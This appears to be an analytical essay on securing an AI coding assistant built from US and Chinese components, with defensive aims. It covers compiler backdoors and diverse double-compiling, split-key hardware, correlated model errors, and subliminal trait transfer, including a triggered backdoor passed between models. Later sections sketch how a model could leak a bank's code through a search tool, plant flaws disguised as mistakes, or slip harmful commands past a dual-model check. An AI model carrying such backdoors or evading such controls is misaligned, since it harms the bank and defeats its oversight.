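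For hardware, Chinese officials have long used the phrase "secure and controllable", which covers the risks of hidden functions and of a foreign government cutting off supply. In December 2023 a state testing agency published a list of approved processors for government computers, all of them Chinese. According to a Financial Times report of March 2024, applicants had to hand over their complete documentation and code, as Huawei did at Banbury. An important criterion was how much of the design and production took place in China, so an American processor could pass the inspection and still be rejected for its origin.

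China may also restrict AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft of 16 October that would control exports of 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt, and later open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk reports that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

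If Beijing refused many licences, foreign customers could keep their old weights but would have to use newer models through the developers' online services, which is riskier than running the weights themselves. American rules that treat both alike would give customers no reason to choose the safer option.

### What a component's origin is evidence of

Origin is good evidence about who can put legal pressure on a supplier. The US Commerce Department relied on this when it found Kaspersky's antivirus software an unacceptable risk, however well it worked, because Russian law could compel the company to cooperate and the software has deep access to a customer's computer. This reasoning does not depend on proof of past sabotage, and good behaviour in a test would not refute it.

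Rules based on origin are also easy to apply. An official can usually establish a company's headquarters and owners from documents, without searching countless possible inputs for one that triggers hidden behavior. A supplier can't pass an origin test by behaving well during an inspection, though it may be able to hide an owner or move its headquarters.

A government's legal pressure on a supplier matters most when the supplier can still change the product, as it can with an online service or a car's software. For weights that a customer has already downloaded, the pressure matters only if the government applied it before release. A rule based on whether the supplier can still change the product would match the risk more closely than one based only on the supplier's nationality. The connected-vehicle rule does this to a small extent by exempting older, unaltered software.

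A component's origin is a much weaker guide to how it behaves. CAISI, for example, got very different hijacking results for two Chinese models. A buyer who relies on origin instead of testing will reject some sound components and accept some bad ones.

Derivatives make even the origin uncertain, because different definitions give different answers:

| Product | Company that released it | Starting weights | Chinese by which definition? |
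|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Cursor, United States | Moonshot, China | Weights, but not company |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42, UAE | Alibaba, China | Weights, but not company |
| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI, UAE | MBZUAI, UAE | Neither |
| The small Llama version of R1 | DeepSeek, China | Meta, United States | Company, but not weights |

A rule based on the company's country would admit Composer 2, even though the model inherits all of Moonshot's training. A rule based on the weights' country of origin would admit the Llama model in which CrowdStrike reported the same political bias as in R1. The connected-vehicle rule would probably exclude both, since a Chinese company helped develop each, but it would then also exclude a derivative with only trivial traces of its Chinese parent model.

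The DHS order's phrase "developed using" has no obvious limit. It could cover a model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or an American program written with DeepSeek's help. The developer of a Qwen derivative might have to trace the model through several earlier owners to fill in a declaration. The carmakers' declarations work better because carmakers have contracts with their suppliers and can demand their records, while a developer who downloads a model from an anonymous account has no way to demand them.

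## Building a dependable whole from parts that may be compromised

Origin rules, model tests and attestation reports each provide evidence about a single component. A bank that buys the coding assistant needs to know whether the whole product is safe, and good evidence about every part may not show that. Conversely, engineers have built systems that stay secure even though some parts are hostile, and two of these designs work better when the suppliers are rivals.

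### Checking one compiler with another

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an attack that nobody can find by reading source code. Thompson altered a compiler for the programming language C in two ways. The first change made the compiler alter the login program to accept an extra password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added a second to hide it. The C compiler is itself written in C, and each version compiles the next. Whenever the altered compiler recognised that it was compiling a new version of itself, it inserted both changes again. Thompson could then restore the original source code, and everyone who compiled it with the altered binary still got an altered compiler.

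*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", but no bank could write all the code it uses.

Wheeler's method asks for much less. It needs a second compiler that nobody has corrupted in the same way as the first. Henry Spencer had outlined the idea in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), supplied a formal proof and tests. Suppose an American agency suspects a Chinese company's compiler, A. It has A's source code, and the company says that it built A by compiling that code with A itself. The agency would then:

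1. compile A's source code with a compiler of separate origin, which produces a new compiler, X;
2. compile the same source code again with X, which produces another compiler, Y;
3. compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X's binary will differ from A's because the two compilers translate the code differently. But if A has not been tampered with, X and A are translations of the same program, so they must give the same output for the same input. Y should therefore be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, Y will lack them and will not match A.

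The second compiler may contain backdoors, as long as the agency is confident that none would affect this particular job. Rivalry helps here because the American agency could use an American compiler and a Chinese agency could repeat the check with a Chinese one. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to deceive both governments. Wheeler warns, however, that ideally no version of the first compiler should ever have been used to build the second, even for its first build. Otherwise, two compilers from rival countries could carry the same hidden code from a common ancestor.

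The method has worked in practice. In one test, Wheeler applied it to a small compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. The comparison found a mismatch, and the differing lines showed that the compiler was looking for a login program. The largest test used Intel's compiler to check GCC, a popular open-source compiler, and produced an exact match.

That match took a lot of work. GCC stored the name of the folder it was built in, so both builds had to use the same folder name. Its build process also copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it. An attempt to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, failed because the project had not recorded exactly how it built the file. The inspectors at Banbury had similar trouble with Huawei, so a failed comparison often reflects poor record-keeping.

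A successful comparison shows only that the binary matches its source code, so someone still has to read the code. For the coding assistant, the check could help establish what the application and the program that loads the model do. It can't be used on the model's weights, because repeating a large model's training exactly is impractical.

### Sharing a key among rival chips

Companies often keep their most important secret keys, such as those for signing software, in special-purpose hardware. One malicious chip in such a device could leak the key. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes a device called Myst that is meant to stay secure even if most of its chips are malicious. Each chip holds only a share of the key. The prototype has 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, and the chips in each group come from different manufacturers.

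For example, suppose the key is 33, and sums start again from 0 when they reach 100. Three chips hold the numbers 17, 45 and 71, which add up to 133, or 33 after the restart. If the makers of the first two chips pool their numbers, they get 62. The third number could still be anything from 0 to 99, so the key could be too. Myst does the same with numbers of up to 78 digits.

To create a key, each chip picks its share of the secret key at random and calculates a public value from which nobody can feasibly recover the share. The chips exchange hashes of their public values before the values themselves, so that a malicious chip can't wait to see the others' values and choose its own to cancel them out. Together the values give the group's public key. To sign a file, each chip produces part of the signature from its own share, and the computer that asked for the signature adds the parts together.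 The whole secret key never exists in one place. A separate controller passes messages between the chips. Because it may also be hostile, the chips sign their messages and encrypt the confidential ones.

If one chip in a group of three is honest, the other two can't recover the key or forge a signature, even with the controller's help. The key is safe even if all three are malicious, as long as their makers don't all work together. An American and a Chinese manufacturer are therefore a better combination than two that answer to the same government. Mavroudis and colleagues name five manufacturers as possible sources, none of them Chinese, so their prototype did not use rivalry in this way.

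The design protects the secrecy of the key but not the availability of the device. Any one chip can stop its group by not working, and each manufacturer has a chip in every group, so any one manufacturer could stop all 40. A design that needed only two of the three chips in each group would keep running if one manufacturer's chips stopped, but two manufacturers could then combine to steal the key. Rival governments sharing such a device would have to decide whether they feared a shutdown or a stolen key more.

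Myst also relies on some people being honest. The operator has to choose the chips and set up the device properly. Every chip runs the same program, so the program's developer has to be trustworthy, and one mistake in the program would affect all the chips. If one company designed all the chips and only the factories differed, the device would protect against a dishonest factory but not a dishonest designer. A hacker who takes over a computer authorized to use Myst can't extract the key, but can get Myst to sign anything.

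Myst took 119 milliseconds to decrypt and 517 milliseconds to sign, in each case less than 1 per cent longer than with a single chip. The signing time excludes a preparatory step of 169 milliseconds per signature, which the device can do in advance. Creating a key took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one. With all 40 groups working, Myst managed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. The 1 per cent figure covers only time, and a buyer also needs three times as many chips for the same output.

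The company behind the coding assistant could use a device like this for the key that signs its software or the key that unlocks its encrypted weights. But the unlocked weights then go to an ordinary AI chip from a single manufacturer. Cryptographers know how to run whole programs on shared data, but doing so would make a large language model enormously slower.

### Chains, spares and shared causes

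Suppose, for illustration, that each of the coding assistant's five layers, from the chips to the application, has an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised, and that any compromised layer can ruin the product. The chance that all five are sound is 0.98^5, or 90.4 per cent, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.6 per cent.

Suppose a task has three redundant parts, like the chips in one of Myst's groups, and an attacker must compromise all three. The risk is 0.02^3, or 0.0008 per cent. Mavroudis and colleagues use the same method to estimate the benefit of adding chips.

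The second result depends heavily on the word "independent". Suppose a tenth of each part's risk comes from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a shared design tool. That cause alone contributes 0.2 per cent. The remaining 1.8 per cent for each part contributes only 0.018^3, or about 0.0006 per cent. The total is about 250 times the earlier figure, and adding more parts hardly reduces it:

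| Arrangement | Risk |
|---|---|
| Five layers, any of which can ruin the product | 9.6% |
| Three redundant parts with no shared cause | 0.0008% |
| Three redundant parts, a tenth of the risk shared | 0.2% |
| Ten redundant parts, a tenth of the risk shared | 0.2% |

Rivalry between suppliers reduces the risk only when the parts are redundant. A product with American chips and a Chinese model depends on both, so either government could damage it without the other's help. Adding an essential part from a third country gives another government the same opportunity.

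The calculation also treats compromise as accidental. A state that can compel one chipmaker can probably compel the others in its territory, so three American chips may protect a customer against the US government little better than one. Nobody knows the true probabilities either. The arithmetic can still guide a buyer's next step, because a buyer who already has three redundant parts will usually gain more by removing a shared cause of compromise than by adding a fourth.

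### Why AI models may fail together

Software engineers have long hoped to get the same benefit from redundant programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote on each answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with a million inputs and, as Wheeler recounts, found that when one version failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with the same training and reference books tend to misread a specification in the same way. It also cites later work showing that several versions can be more reliable than one even when their failures are not independent.

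AI models have even more in common than those programmers did. Most developers train on much of the same public web and use similar designs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder for a buyer to use two good models to check each other.

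Part of this agreement comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Even unrelated models would therefore match more than a third of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree "too much" can change drastically with the choice of baseline.

Forecasting studies have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. But the study calculates each error by subtracting the actual outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned nothing in common.

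The evidence is clearer for copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies had about as much forecasting power as 1.4 independent forecasters. A buyer might also end up with near-copies by accident. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A bank that paid for both so that it could check one against the other would have gained almost no protection from their errors.

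All of these studies measure mistakes, not sabotage. Wheeler argues that two teams may easily make the same error but are extremely unlikely to plant the same hidden attack by chance. Similarly, an American and a Chinese developer should be very unlikely to choose the same secret trigger for their models. Rival models could therefore be a better check on each other's sabotage than on each other's mistakes, unless the sabotage has a shared source. An outsider might have poisoned web pages that both developers collected, or both models might be built on the same base model. One model might also have been trained on the other's answers, as American agencies allege happened with several Chinese models.

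### Traits that pass between models

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything besides numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and a small version of Qwen2.5 as the models in which Cloud's team found the effect.

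The trait passed when the teacher and student shared a base model, but Cloud and colleagues did not find it passing between models that had started from different random weights. Their mathematical explanation is that, under certain conditions, if a student starts from the same weights as the teacher, learning to imitate any of the teacher's output moves its weights toward the teacher's. The student can therefore acquire the trait while learning to imitate the numbers. If the starting weights differ, the same adjustment need not have the same effect.

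This suggested that a buyer could avoid the problem by choosing models with different bases. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found weaker transfer without a shared base. They trained many small students on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They then counted how often a student became more likely to name that animal than every student in a control group:

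| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The difference was less clear when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of its finished text. In those experiments, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A company that copies a rival's model through its online service normally sees only the text, or at most a few of the probabilities.

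How the buyer trains the student matters too. Many companies fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method that needs less computing power and restricts how far the weights can change. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that this restriction can make a student more likely, not less, to pick up its teacher's traits. The students were trained on 25,800 lists of numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with the most restricted adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights could all change freely. Tang and colleagues also found the effect without adapters, although *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* had argued that adapters caused it.

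A liking for cats is very different from a backdoor, and most of Tang and colleagues' models were tiny. But Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to pass a triggered switch to German between copies of a single model, and that behaviour is much closer to a backdoor. A company that has one Qwen derivative write training data for another is in the same position. A bank choosing a model to check Composer 2's work should similarly avoid other derivatives of Kimi K2.5, and it can do so only if suppliers record which models produced their training data.

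### Safe parts that leak when connected

Parts that are sound and share no cause of failure can still make an unsafe product. Assume–guarantee reasoning is one way to look for such problems. An engineer writes down what each part guarantees and what it assumes about the others, then checks that some other part guarantees each assumption.

For example, the coding assistant might include a filter that is guaranteed to stop any command on a forbidden list, provided that every command passes through it. The cloud's network settings have to guarantee that, and they can do so only if the cloud is running the right software. Attestation provides evidence that it is, but only for a customer who trusts the chipmaker. The chain eventually ends in an assumption that no other part guarantees, and the customer has to decide whether to accept it.

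Writing the chain down also exposes circular arguments. A cloud company may say its server is safe because the application sends it only safe commands, while the application's developer says the server will refuse unsafe ones. Each relies on the other to block unsafe commands, so one could pass through both.

This reasoning works well for claims that a particular event never happens. Secrecy is harder, because it depends on what an observer can infer. Daryl McCullough showed that parts that each keep a secret on their own can leak it when connected, a problem he examined in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

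Two machines can together reveal a secret that neither reveals alone, even when both work correctly. Suppose machines A and B send each other secret messages at random, and A also receives secret messages from outside. At some point both stop, and each announces whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. A's announcement alone reveals nothing about the outside messages, because A may have sent any number of its own. B's announcement alone also reveals nothing about them. But every message between the machines adds one to both totals, so if one total is odd and the other even, an observer who hears both announcements can tell that A received an odd number of messages from outside.

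McCullough proposed a stricter property called restrictiveness. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), he described it as a limit on what users can infer about sensitive information, and wrote that a system has it when all of its parts do. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that an older secrecy property, non-interference, also holds for a system whose parts all have it, provided they are connected without feedback, meaning that no part's output returns to it through another. They also gave a method for connecting parts with feedback. These results apply to systems with precise specifications, and nobody has such a specification for a large language model.

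In a coding assistant, the model normally writes a command, a tool runs it, and the result goes back to the model. Suppose a bank uses a model that can read its source code but has no internet connection, and a search tool that has a connection but can't read the code. Neither can leak the code alone, but once the bank connects them, the model can put a line of code into a search query and the tool will send it out. Accurate tests of the model and the tool separately could miss this, so someone has to test the assembled product.

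### An assurance case for the coding assistant

Suppose the bank runs the assistant in a rented American cloud, on American chips, with weights that an American firm adapted from a Chinese model. The bank turns off web search and sends every command through a separate filter. The claim in a short assurance case might be that the assistant will not send the bank's source code outside approved servers or run a harmful command. The argument is that other parts of the system prevent the model from doing either, even if it tries.

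| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption | Who can check the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can act only through the filter | Network settings, and failed attempts to get round them | The cloud's software enforces the settings | The cloud company, and partly the bank |
| The filter's binary does what its source code says | A source review and a check with two compilers | Nobody has corrupted both compilers in the same way | **No party, completely** |
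| The filter stops harmful commands | Tests with hostile commands | The rules cover every harmful command | **No party, completely** |
| The server is running the approved filter | An attestation report | The chip reports honestly, and its maker's keys are safe | **No party, completely** |
| Nobody has tampered with the server | Audits of the data centre | The cloud company's staff are honest | The cloud company, partly |

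The bank has replaced an assumption about a trillion weights with assumptions about smaller programs that people can read, so its case doesn't depend on the Chinese developer's honesty. The bank still has to trust the chipmaker, so a Chinese bank could examine the same evidence and reject the case.

The claim also leaves out the code that the assistant writes. If the model puts a subtle flaw into the bank's payment system, the filter will detect only an ordinary change to a file. To cover this, the bank would have to assume that its reviewers and scanners can find a flaw designed to look like a mistake. No party can fully check that assumption either. The bank could limit the damage by keeping the assistant away from its payment system, but it would lose some of the benefit it paid for.

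### What rival chips and rival models can compare

Redundancy is easiest when there is one right answer. The main flight computer of the Boeing 777 repeats its calculations on three processors and takes a majority vote. An operator could similarly run the same AI model weights on the same request using chips from an American and a Chinese manufacturer. If the calculation used only whole numbers, the results should match exactly. With ordinary AI arithmetic, rounding would cause small differences, so a compromised chip could alter its results slightly without being detected.

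This comparison could catch a chip that gives false results, but not one that gives correct results while copying secrets. It could even increase the risk of a leak, because two manufacturers' chips would have access to the data instead of one. Myst avoids this problem because none of its chips ever holds the whole secret.

The tasks given to models usually have more than one right answer. An American and a Chinese model asked to repair the same bug may write two different programs that both work, so a difference between the programs is not evidence of sabotage. Asking a third model to judge brings back the problem of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

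The bank can sometimes turn an open-ended task into one whose results can be compared. If each model writes a program to calculate loan interest, the bank can run both on the same loans and check that they agree to the penny. Testing them on past loans could miss a flaw that affects only one account number, so the bank would have to keep running both programs on every new loan. Even then, the comparison would miss a flaw that leaves the interest unchanged but lets an outsider read the customer's records.

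The bank can also ask both models a narrow question, such as whether a command would delete customer records, and block the command if either answers yes. A dishonest model could then let a dangerous command through only if the other model also missed the danger. This check causes more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags one harmless command in 100, the bank could block up to two in 100.
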